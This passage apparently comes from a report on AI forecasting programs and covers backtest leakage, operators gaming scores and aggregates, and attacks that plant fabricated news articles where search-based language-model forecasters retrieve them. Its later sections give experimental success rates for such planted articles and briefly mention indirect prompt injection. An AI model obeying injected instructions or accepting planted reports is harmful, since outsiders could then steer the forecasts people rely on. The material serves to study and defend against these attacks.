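A model may have learned outcomes during training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a US Federal Reserve statement from 2021. If its training data include later commentary, the model can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. Choosing questions after the model's stated training cutoff does not fully solve this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that it could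 have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and an auditor uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have resolved by 2025 only if the answer is No. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. Questions written from old news can also reveal what happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

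Programs that search the web can find outcomes even when their searches have a date limit. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

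Some of these pages had changed since publication. A North Korean missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023, and a page from 2016 had a sidebar link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened.

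A language model was much more accurate when the pages it was given leaked the answer. It scored 0.108 with pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer, compared with 0.242 with pages that contained no later information and 0.244 with no pages. These results show how misleading a leaky backtest can be, but they don't measure the typical effect, because the 93 questions were chosen because the search had revealed their answers.

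Saving web pages before the questions resolve removes most of this problem. FutureSearch has built a test this way, but El Lahib and colleagues point out that the test still uses today's Google to rank the saved pages. If an event later became important, Google may now rank old articles about it higher than it would have at the time.

A drop in a model's scores after its training cutoff does not prove that it memorized earlier outcomes, though auditors often check for memorization this way. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, although none could have seen the answers. Models legitimately know more about events soon after their training ends, and this produces the same pattern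 of scores as leakage.

Even slight leakage of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leakage and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w), or 75% when w is one half. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, where the model would otherwise have scored badly.

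Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the audited model with one whose training ended too early to include any of the outcomes. If the audited model scores 0.05 better on questions before its cutoff than on those after it, and the comparison model scores 0.04 better on the same earlier questions, then leakage accounts for about 0.01 of the difference. This works only if recent knowledge helps both models equally, and a weak comparison model can make leakage look larger than it is.

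Their other method looks for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff. Using these methods, they found a sign of leakage in one case. In five other models that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. Backtests can therefore be useful evidence, but an auditor needs more than the scores to interpret them.

### Disputes over claims of parity

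Several 2024 papers claimed that language models could match or beat human forecasters. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* argued that four of them claimed too much. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and disclosed that simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* treated two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. By this standard, someone who always answered 50% and scored 0.25 would have matched the human crowd, which scored 0.19. The paper's 31 questions were also too few to detect a modest difference between forecasters.

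FutureSearch thought the paper by Halawi and colleagues was by far the best of the four and objected mainly to its presentation. According to the abstract, the system came close to the human crowd, but the system's average score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. A third paper compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with forecasts a program made later, and relied on Google's date filter to exclude newer information.

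*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* reported that a system built on GPT-4o had beaten the Metaculus crowd. Halawi tested the system on different questions and did not reproduce the result. FutureSearch pointed out that the system beat the crowd only after its forecasts were statistically adjusted, and that a fair comparison might adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way. FutureSearch's conclusion that no program was close to the crowd is now out of date, but its objections to these tests still apply.

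The 2026 dispute over ForecastBench is about the use of live market prices, not leaked outcomes. Good Judgment writes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it suspects some entrants look up these prices when they submit instead of doing their own analysis. Logs of what each program read would largely settle whether they do.

### Metaculus's disclosure rules

Metaculus's bot tournaments have rules on human input, comments and code inspection that cover some of what an auditor needs. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of how it works.

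In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, Metaculus announced a compulsory survey about the models and methods that bots had used the previous autumn. Bot makers who did not complete it would be ineligible for prizes in the spring. Earlier surveys had been compulsory only for prize winners. Metaculus also does some checks on winners before paying them.

The comments give stated reasons, and the code shows how a bot is supposed to work. But the basic rules don't require operators to save the pages their bots read or the output of each model run. Someone who inspects the code in May can confirm that it has no step for human input, but may be unable to tell whether the same version ran in February or why the bot forecast 85% then.

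### Influence that leaves no record

If a program contributes directly to an aggregate, an auditor can calculate what the aggregate would have been without it. In the earlier Nvidia example, the program forecast 3% with a weight of 0.2, and the aggregate was 58.2% before rounding. Removing the program gives (58.2 − 0.2 × 3)/0.8 = 72%, the average of the people's forecasts. For a median, the auditor needs each person's forecast, but the calculation is just as certain.

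With human-mediated entry, the same program moved the aggregate to 44.4% because people went 40% of the way towards its forecast. An auditor who doesn't know the 40% figure has to guess it. If she guesses 30%, she estimates the people's original average at 62%, and if she guesses 50%, she gets 86%. A fairly small error in her guess therefore changes the estimate a lot.

A platform can estimate this reliance by showing the program's forecast to a random half of its users. If those who see it average 44.4% and the others average 72%, seeing it moved people 27.6 of the 69 points between 72% and the program's forecast, or 40% of the way. The random groups in SAGE let Benjamin and colleagues estimate the model's average effect in a similar way, but not how much it had influenced any one person, even though users could justify their forecasts in a text box.

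This method doesn't work for a chatbot that people consult in another browser tab. The platform receives only their final forecasts and can't form a comparison group because it doesn't know who used the chatbot. It could ask people to declare their use of AI, but some would forget or prefer not to say. A close match between a person's forecast and a program's wouldn't prove copying either.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many people on forecasting platforms use AI without saying so. The nearest figure comes from Ming's pilot study, in which 24 of the 42 people who had a language model mostly adopted its answer. They had the model as part of an experiment, so the share among experienced volunteers could be much lower.

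## Gaming by the people who run the programs

Someone who runs a bot may submit something other than the program's best forecast, either to shift an aggregate that other people act on or only to win points and prizes. People who forecast for themselves face the same temptations, so the choice between direct and human-mediated entry depends on whether programs make each kind of gaming easier or more damaging.

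### Many accounts under one owner

Suppose 21 people forecast honestly, one at 20%, one at 21% and so on up to 40%. The median and the mean are both 30%. If someone adds ten accounts that all forecast 90%, the median rises to 35% and the mean to about 49%.

The median limits the effect of added accounts at first, moving by only half a point for each one. With 20 added accounts it is 40%, the highest honest forecast. But the 21st raises it to 65%, and the 22nd gives the attacker a majority and raises it to 90%.

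Direct entry makes this attack easy because bots are officially allowed into the aggregate and one program can post under 22 names. Under human-mediated entry, declared bots have no vote, so the attacker has to pass the accounts off as people. Excluding bots does little to stop this on a site that asks only for an email address, since a language model can vary the forecasts slightly and write a different comment for each account.

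A platform could look for accounts that make similar forecasts, but honest bots often make similar forecasts too. Metaculus itself ran more than a third of the bots in its spring 2026 tournament, all with the same prompt. A detector strict enough to catch careful attackers would probably flag many of these bots as well.

Extra accounts can also raise their owner's score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe an owner who opens puppet accounts and has them forecast badly on the questions she answers. Suppose she and 20 other people all average a Brier score of 0.15, so she is level with the average of the others. If she adds ten puppets that average 0.60, the average of the other 30 accounts rises to 0.30, and she is now 0.15 better than that average. Everyone else who answered those questions gets the same boost, so she gains only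 on people who skipped them. Sempere and Lawsen present this as a weakness in the scoring, not as something they caught anyone doing.

Metaculus allows each user one prize-eligible bot, but a puppet can distort the leaderboard without being eligible for a prize. Direct entry makes the damage worse because the puppets' bad forecasts also go into the aggregate.

Groups of accounts that seem to act together are already common on at least one prediction market. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi (2025) looked for Polymarket accounts that traded mainly with one another, and estimated that trades among these accounts made up about a quarter of the platform's historical volume. A likely motive was to look active in case Polymarket later rewarded active accounts. These trades are evidence that people run many accounts, but they don't have to move the price,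 so they aren't evidence that those people distort forecasts.

### Collusion between programs

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty from forecasters who act separately. If they cooperate, they can improve their total score by agreeing to report the same number. Suppose one program's estimate is 40% and another's is 80%. The table shows their total Brier score, where lower is better.

| Reports | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
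|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Their combined Brier score falls by 0.08 whatever happens. If the platform pays by score, the owners make a riskless profit and can agree in advance how to split it. Chun and Shachter proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) that every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions allows such a profit whenever the colluders disagree. Under the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so programs at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much by both reporting 50% as programs at 40% and 60%. Under the logarithmic rule, the colluders can average their log-odds instead, which gives about 62% in the first example.

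Chun and Shachter point out that an aggregator who pays by Brier score and only ever takes the plain mean still gets the right number, because the mean is 60% whether or not the programs collude. But if the second program has a better record and deserves three times the weight, honest forecasts would give an aggregate of 70%, while collusion makes it 60%. The colluding programs also get identical scores, so the aggregator can't learn which one to trust next time.

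An aggregator can't learn much about the experts' beliefs by working backwards from their reports. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts believe 40%, 50% and 90%. They are guaranteed a profit if they all report the same probability, anywhere from 54.6% to 63.7%, so the aggregator can't be sure even of their average belief.

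Many contests score entrants against one another, so colluders' profit comes from the other entrants. If each entrant's result is their own score minus the average of everyone's, two colluders in a field of ten keep 80% of the gain. A coalition of the whole field gains nothing, and the total profit tends to be largest when the coalition is about half the field. Chun and Shachter also describe a website that collects people's forecasts, enters the average under every person's name, and pays each person what their own forecast would have earned. The website is certain to profit whenever its users disagree, even if it knows nothing about the questions.

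Someone who owns several paid bots is in the same position as that website and needs no agreement with anyone. Separate owners can add an averaging step to their code that runs on every question. Human forecasters would have to find each other, share their forecasts and trust each other to divide the money, so direct entry makes collusion easier wherever a platform pays for scores. Human-mediated entry can lose the same information by accident when many people move towards one program's number, but nobody profits from it.

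Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that makes riskless collusion impossible. With m forecasters, it pays each one

own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + an adjustment

where the adjustment depends only on the others' forecasts and the outcome. A forecaster can't change the last two terms, so honesty is still the best policy for anyone acting alone. For a group, the terms combine so that its total pay depends only on its average report, and changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

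The rule would be hard to use with many forecasters. With ten, the multiplier is 81, so if the others' average forecast scores 0.01 better, a forecaster loses 0.81, nearly the whole range of an ordinary Brier score. The rule also prevents only guaranteed profits, so colluders who accept some risk may still be able to raise their expected total.

### Prizes for the top ranks

Few platforms pay everyone by score. Most rank the entrants and give prizes to those at the top, which changes what an entrant should submit. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing on one question. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports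 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she has an 80% chance of winning by her own estimate. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18, but the prize depends only on which forecaster scores better.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a Kaggle contest on college basketball in 2017, said in an interview that he had modelled his rivals' submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

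An owner of several bots can gamble with less risk. If three of a contest's questions are toss-ups, eight bots can cover every combination of 0% and 100% on those three and submit the same honest forecasts on everything else. One of them is certain to be right on all three, which puts it 0.75 Brier points ahead of an equally good rival who answered 50%. A single bot that gambled this way would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. The other seven bots score worse than the rival, but the contest doesn't penalize the owner for that. Metaculus allows only one prize-eligible bot per user, which prevents this unless the owner enters under more than one name.

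Exaggeration by separate entrants may harm the aggregate less than expected. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than an average of honest ones. Exaggerating has much the same effect as extremizing, which often improves an average. But if the aggregator extremizes too, the result is overconfident.

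A program that is far ahead of its rivals has the opposite incentive, to be too cautious. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contest where one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest answer 50% to everything. Suppose there are 32 questions and she knows that the likelier answer to each has a 90% chance. If she reports 90%, she wins if the likelier answer is correct on at least 23 questions. If she reports 70%, she needs only 20, and her chance of losing falls from about 1 in 1,200 to almost zero.

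Her gain is tiny, but the forecasts an aggregator most needs are now 20 points off. Adding questions doesn't remove the problem, contrary to what many people who run contests believe. Monroe and colleagues did find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both could win and each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. These conditions may fit the top of a close leaderboard better than a field with one outstanding bot.

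Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice if it always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. Their solution is a lottery called ELF. On a single question with n entrants, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example with two forecasters, the first now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. For a contest with many independent questions, they suggest a separate lottery on each question, with the prize going to whoever wins the most.

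This makes it slow to find the best forecaster. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the number of questions ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, compared with log n for ordinary ranking of honest entrants. With 274 bots, ELF would need 274 times as many questions, ignoring constant factors. The researchers know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF.

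The lottery also makes extra accounts more valuable. With n entries, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, so an owner with one of 100 equally good bots has a 1% chance. If she adds nine copies, she has 10 of 109 entries and about a 9% chance. Under ordinary ranking, the nine identical copies would only tie with the original. A platform that adopted ELF to stop exaggeration would therefore need stricter limits on entries.

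Srinivasan and colleagues propose avoiding lotteries by reducing the luck in the scores. Their method compares each entrant's forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% no longer gets a terrible score. On data from Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than Brier scores did.

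They have not fully proved that honesty is the best strategy under this method, and the method could favor someone who owns many good bots. In that dataset, the best reference group was roughly the top 5% of entrants, which would be about 14 in a field of 274 bots. If one person owned 14 accurate and nearly identical bots, each could be scored largely against the others. The method may also penalize a bot that is right because it has information its peers lack.

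Prizes for rank lead operators to exaggerate their bots' forecasts, whether or not the platform includes those forecasts in its aggregate. If bots contribute directly, the exaggeration enters the aggregate, but the aggregator can use each bot's record to estimate how much it usually exaggerates and correct for that. If people read the bots' forecasts and then submit their own, they have to notice the exaggeration themselves, and part of it reaches the aggregate if they don't.

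### Copying a visible aggregate

The safest way to get a decent score is often to copy everyone else. Suppose three people forecast 30%, 50% and 70%, and a bot submits their average, 50%. Its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while the three people's scores average about 0.277. The bot is certain to beat that average for the same mathematical reason that colluders benefit from averaging their forecasts, but it doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

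Sempere and Lawsen showed that under relative Brier scoring, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does at least as well by copying the average forecast as by skipping the question. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, judged that a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by copying the median on every question, under the points system then in use.

Copied forecasts add no information, and they can slow the aggregate's response to news. Suppose 20 people forecast 30% and 20 bots copy them. News then moves all the people to 70%, but the mean rises only to 50% because the bots are still at 30%. If the bots copy the new mean, it rises to 60%, then to 65%, and so on towards 70%. This delay is short if the bots update every few minutes, but if they never update, the mean stays at 50%.

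Metaculus wrote in 2024 that a bot that copied the Community Prediction "would do extremely well" without being able to reason. It therefore closes bot questions before the Community Prediction appears and favours questions for which a good probability is hard to find elsewhere. In early 2025, Metaculus opened ten bot questions at a random hour each weekday and closed them at the end of the hour. When Metaculus repeats a question, entrants may be able to see the earlier forecasts. Partly for this reason, it proposed counting the second version half as much as the first and the third version a third as much.

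These precautions suit a test better than a working aggregate. A bot that forecasts once during a single hour can't respond to later news, and one that updates for months will eventually see the aggregate. Hiding the aggregate for longer would also keep it from readers who came to see it.

Copying is somewhat easier for programs than for people, because a few lines of code can do it on every question. It does more harm under direct entry, because the copies count toward the aggregate. If the platform keeps the bots' forecasts separate, copying mainly hides how much they would otherwise differ from people's.

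### Spending a good record

An aggregator that gives more weight to forecasters with good records gives them a reason to seek a good record, and the simplest way to get one is to choose easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.09 should answer only questions where the chance is below 10% or above 90%, because any other question will worsen her expected average even if she knows the exact probability.

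Suppose a bot answers 400 questions about unlikely events, each with a true chance of 1%, and gets an average score of 0.01. Twenty people who answered ordinary questions each average 0.20. If the platform sets weights in inverse proportion to these scores, the bot has as much weight as all 20 people together. On the question its owner cares about, the people forecast 30%, the bot forecasts 90%, and the aggregate is 60%.

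Comparing forecasters only on questions they share removes most of this advantage. If the aggregate is at 5% and the event is impossible, a bot that forecasts 0% gains only 0.0025. But relative scores don't stop the owner of a good bot from misreporting. The bot can earn its weight with honest forecasts on 400 questions, averaging 0.10, before the owner submits a single false one. Even if that forecast scores 0.81, the bot's average rises only to 0.102, and the owner can do the same again a month later.

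Direct entry makes this attack easier for two reasons. First, a program can answer hundreds of questions for the cost of computation, while a person might need a year to answer as many. Second, a formula gives the bot's forecast the same weight whether it is absurd or sensible. People who saw the bot jump to 90% might ask why, but they might also trust it because of its record. If they moved 40% of the way from 30% to 90%, their aggregate would be 54%, not much better than the formula's 60%.

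A limit on each forecaster's weight restricts how much influence a forecaster can gain from a good record. With a 5% limit, the same false forecast moves the aggregate from 30% to 33%. The limit makes the aggregate less accurate if a program's operator is honest and the program is much better than everyone else, because the most accurate aggregate would then give the program most of the weight.

### Manipulators in markets

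In a prediction market, pushing the price away from the truth costs money. Robin Hanson has argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because their losses reward informed traders for correcting the price.

For example, suppose a market uses his market scoring rule with b set to 100, and an event with a 30% chance is priced at 0.30. A manipulator who pushes the price to 0.60 pays $55.96 and loses $18.38 on average. A trader who knows the true chance can then push the price back to 0.30 and gain the same $18.38 on average. If traders expect manipulators to turn up often, they have a reason to research the question and keep money ready.

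A platform that counts votes has no such mechanism. Someone who sees 22 puppets at 90% can enter 30% and may earn a good score for it, but she has only one vote. In a market, she could keep trading until the price was right or her money ran out.

The argument depends on informed traders being present, having enough money and recognising the manipulation. *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which some traders received an extra payment for high prices. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators. However, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) reports that prices stopped being informative when manipulators had plenty of money and wanted only to mislead observers. People who relied on those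 prices made worse forecasts.

Field evidence also suggests that correction can be slow. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, made random trades in 817 live markets. Prices tended to drift back, but some of the effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or an outside source of probabilities.

Manipulators don't always lose money. In 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Sempere and Lawsen report that the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting site PredictIt, and ended the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 and sold at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the firm mainly wanted to fool the press, and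 a man who spoke for the firm denied that it set out to move the market. Hanson's argument doesn't cover this method, because other traders, misled by the false story, move the price and bear the losses.

Programs can be used to manipulate market prices or to correct them. A program that monitors thousands of small contracts can correct a false price within seconds, which may be the best defence where few people trade. A manipulator's program can keep pushing the price back to the false level for as long as its owner has money. Banning programs would remove many of the traders that correct prices, while manipulators could still trade by hand.

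### Defences and their costs

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, though an attacker can still borrow friends' names. They would also drive away some forecasters who need a pseudonym, such as officials who can't comment publicly. Checking only bot owners would cost less and drive away fewer forecasters, but it would give attackers a reason to register their bots as human.

Limiting each owner to one entry stops the simplest attacks, but it also prevents a company with two systems from contributing both, even if their errors differ. A gentler rule gives each owner one vote and divides it among the owner's bots, so that ten bots get a tenth of a vote each. Both rules require the platform to know who owns each bot, and inspecting the code may not show that.

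A cap on the combined weight of all bots works even if nobody knows who owns them. If bots share 20% of the weight in the example of 21 people, the weighted median can't rise above 33%, however many bots forecast 90%. But under the cap, an attacker's bots take weight from honest ones. If an attacker adds 1,000 bots to a field of 274, the honest bots' share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 4%. The cap also doesn't limit bots that pose as people.

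Robust aggregation, such as a median, limits the effect of extreme forecasts, whoever submits them. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, protects less unless it drops many of them. With the ten false accounts at 90%, dropping six forecasts from each end still leaves a mean of 45%. Both methods also limit the influence of honest outliers. If one program has found decisive evidence and forecasts 95%, adding its forecast to those of the 21 people raises the median only from 30% to 30.5%.

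Making influence depend on money at risk removes the advantage of having many accounts, because 22 accounts with $10 each have the same influence as one with $220. This is the only one of these defences that works even if the platform doesn't know who its users are. It favours rich participants over accurate ones, at least at first, and gambling laws may restrict it. An attacker who stands to gain millions from a misleading forecast may also consider the stake a small expense.

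## Gaming the programs through what they read

Without opening an account, an outsider can move a forecast by publishing a false or slanted story where search services will index it. A bot looking for news about the question retrieves the story and changes its forecast, which moves the aggregate. Bots that share a language model and a search provider may all find the story within minutes and interpret it the same way.

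A false story spreads less evenly among people than among bots, because people read different sources at different times. Suppose ten bots and ten people all forecast 30%. Nine bots find the story on their next search, two people see it that day, and all eleven move to 80%. The people's median stays at 30%, but the median of all 20 forecasts jumps to 80%. If the bots had only 20% of the total weight, about a third of the weight would be at 80%, and the weighted median would stay at 30%.

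People fall for false reports too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites a fake 2021 press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, Avon's shares rose 20% after someone filed a fake takeover offer with the US securities regulator. Some of the buyers may have been trading programs, but the Avon case is older than today's language models.

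A web page can also contain instructions addressed to the program, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Microsoft and others offer filters that look for such instructions. A false news story is harder to filter out because it contains only claims about the world, which a forecasting program is supposed to use.

### How far one article moves a forecast

Zhang and Stadie tested how a single fabricated article affected forecasts on 183 questions about share prices and 308 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. They used saved archives of real news and published nothing on the web. In the first test, they placed the article among the five passages that a language model read before forecasting. When the model had originally favored the opposite outcome to the article's, it switched 82% of the time on share-price questions and 74% of the time on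 the others.

Some of those switches would have happened anyway, since running the models again without the article reversed 17% of the share-price forecasts. Adding just any article doesn't explain the rest, because a genuine one changed the model's call on a share price (up, down or too small to act on) in 22% of cases, compared with 64% for the fabricated one.

In the second test, the programs searched the archive themselves. The test compared a program that searches once with reconstructions of two more elaborate systems, the AIA Forecaster from Bridgewater's AIA Labs and xAI's entry on ForecastBench. Each cell shows how often the program found the article, followed by how many opposing forecasts switched sides.

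| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | xAI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The elaborate systems found the article far more often because they search many times. Ten independent searches with a 17% chance each would find it 84% of the time. Once found, the article had less effect, because each of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents read it alongside about 21 other passages. On share prices, the single-search program's 33% switch rate is mostly noise, since about 20% of its forecasts switched even when it hadn't found the article.

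These archives held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so an article on the open web would face much more competition. But *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used an archive of 17.4 million news articles, and its programs still retrieved 84% of the articles planted for each question. Of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line, one planted article pushed 56% across and ten pushed 89%. Random variation alone accounted for about 12%. In one case, five planted articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

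Lu and Zhang used small models that were poor forecasters to begin with. With access to news, the models had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.250. Because 15% of the questions resolved Yes, forecasting 15% on every question would have earned a better score, 0.127. Even balanced articles tended to raise the models' forecasts. After adjusting for that effect, five articles arguing for Yes moved the forecasts by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

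An aggregator that checks only a program's scores may miss an attack. In Zhang and Stadie's share-price test, the models' accuracy about the direction of the price fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it was right, so average accuracy hardly changed. Planted articles arguing for No even improved the score of one of Lu and Zhang's programs, from 0.250 to 0.217, because most of the questions resolved No. A program could therefore keep its good record and its weight in the aggregate while an outsider chose its forecasts.

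The effect was weaker for more distant events. On ForecastBench's share-price questions, the article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about the next seven days but 54% of those about the next 30 days.

### Misleading text without an attacker

Neither experiment gave the same articles to people. The nearest comparison is in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which matched 1,613 genuine news items with changes in the Metaculus Community Prediction. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the crowd's, but by much less.

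This seems to contradict the experiments with planted articles, but those used different material. Each planted article reported invented events that pointed clearly towards one side, though it was not supposed to state the answer. Yuan and colleagues chose each news item automatically, by its similarity to a forecaster's comment, and gave the models only a short snippet. Their models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A program could plausibly underreact to vague news and still accept a dramatic false report.

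Genuine news can also mislead a program. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes models that gave too much weight to recent stories and switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading rumours. In another case, a question used the acronym MATS for an academic programme. Most of the search results were about a trucking show with the same initials, so the model forecast the wrong thing.

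Irrelevant text can also disturb a model, especially if it is on a related subject, as most irrelevant search results are. In question-answering tests, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant passages from the same field affected models' confidence and accuracy more than passages from a completely different field.

Some errors come from the model's memory. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models disagreed with market prices mainly because they confidently misremembered past events, and less because they lacked knowledge. Disagreeing with a market isn't always a mistake, but a program that misremembers last year's figure starts from a wrong number, whatever it reads next.

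### Near-certain mistakes and caps

These errors do most harm when the program is almost sure of its answer. Suppose a question asks whether a country will report more than 50,000 cases of a disease. The official table gives figures in thousands and shows 62. A bot reads this as 62 cases and forecasts 0.1%, while everyone else says 90%. When the question resolves Yes, the bot's head-to-head score against another forecaster is

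100 × ln(0.001/0.9) = −680

The bot loses 340 points instead if its code limits forecasts to between 3% and 97%. But it then also forecasts 97% when it would have correctly forecast 99.9%, which loses it about 3 points each time. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if more than about 1 in 116 of its near-certain forecasts is wrong.

The cap's effect on the aggregate depends on how the platform combines forecasts. With nine forecasts of 90% and one of 0.1%, averaging log-odds gives 78%, and capping the mistaken forecast at 3% raises this to 84%. With or without the cap, the mean is 81% and the median is 90%. A platform that averages log-odds therefore has the most to gain from capping the forecasts it receives, even if the bots' owners don't benefit.

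The equivalent of a cap for numeric questions is to spread a small share of the probability over a wide range, so that a mistake about units doesn't leave the true value with almost none. Caps don't prevent a planted article from moving a forecast from 30% to 80%. They also work badly for rare disasters, where a forecast of 3% could be 30 times too high.

### Errors that return as confirmation

Programs read published aggregates and market prices, and other programs read their forecasts. Suppose ten programs forecast 30% and a platform publishes their mean. One of them then raises its forecast to 80% because of a false story and keeps it there, which raises the mean to 35%. The other nine treat the mean as evidence and move halfway towards it, to 32.5%. This raises the mean to about 37%, and the nine move halfway towards the new mean.

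After ten rounds, the nine programs are at 50% and the mean is 53%, although none of the nine has received any new information about the event. If they update every hour, this takes less than half a day. The program that relied on the story can now treat the others' movement toward its forecast as support.

The error keeps growing because each program treats its latest forecast as its own evidence, even though that forecast already includes the published mean. If the nine started from their original 30% each time and moved halfway to the latest mean, they would stop at about 34.5%, with the mean at 39%. A developer can make this possible by storing the forecast that the program made before it saw anyone else's.

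Leaving bots out of the published aggregate breaks this loop only if people don't use the bots' forecasts. If they do, the false story still affects the human aggregate, and bots that read that aggregate may treat it as independent human judgment. In a market, the error affects every program that uses the price until a better-informed trader corrects it.

Xu and colleagues list another kind of feedback, between forecasts and events, as an open problem. For example, a published 60% chance that a bank will fail might lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. The forecast would then look accurate even if the program had based it on a false report.

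### What a human reviewer can catch

A person reviewing a bot's forecast could easily notice wrong units, or an answer about trucks to a question about an academic programme. False news is harder to spot, but the bot will usually mention the article it came from. When Sarfati and colleagues planted misleading articles, their model cited and accepted the article on 81% of questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%.

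A reviewer could often catch an invented event by checking for a second report. Zhang and Stadie searched the web for each invented event before using the article, to make sure that no real report existed. A reviewer who did the same search would have found nothing and could have held the forecast back. She might also hold back a forecast based on a genuine exclusive, because only one outlet has the story in its first hours.

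The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a language model that reviews the agents' forecasts. In 29% of the runs where Zhang and Stadie gave the agents the fabricated article, the supervisor's output flagged that the event had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the agents' average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A human reviewer who notices such problems also needs the authority to act on them.

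She also has to check the bot's forecast before adopting it. In the example with ten people, two had read the false story. If five of the others copied a bot's 80% without checking, seven of the ten would be at 80%, making the human median 80%. Human-mediated entry would then give the attacker the same result as direct entry. This is a realistic risk, because more than half of the people who had a language model in Ming's pilot study mostly adopted its answer, although they were not experienced forecasters.

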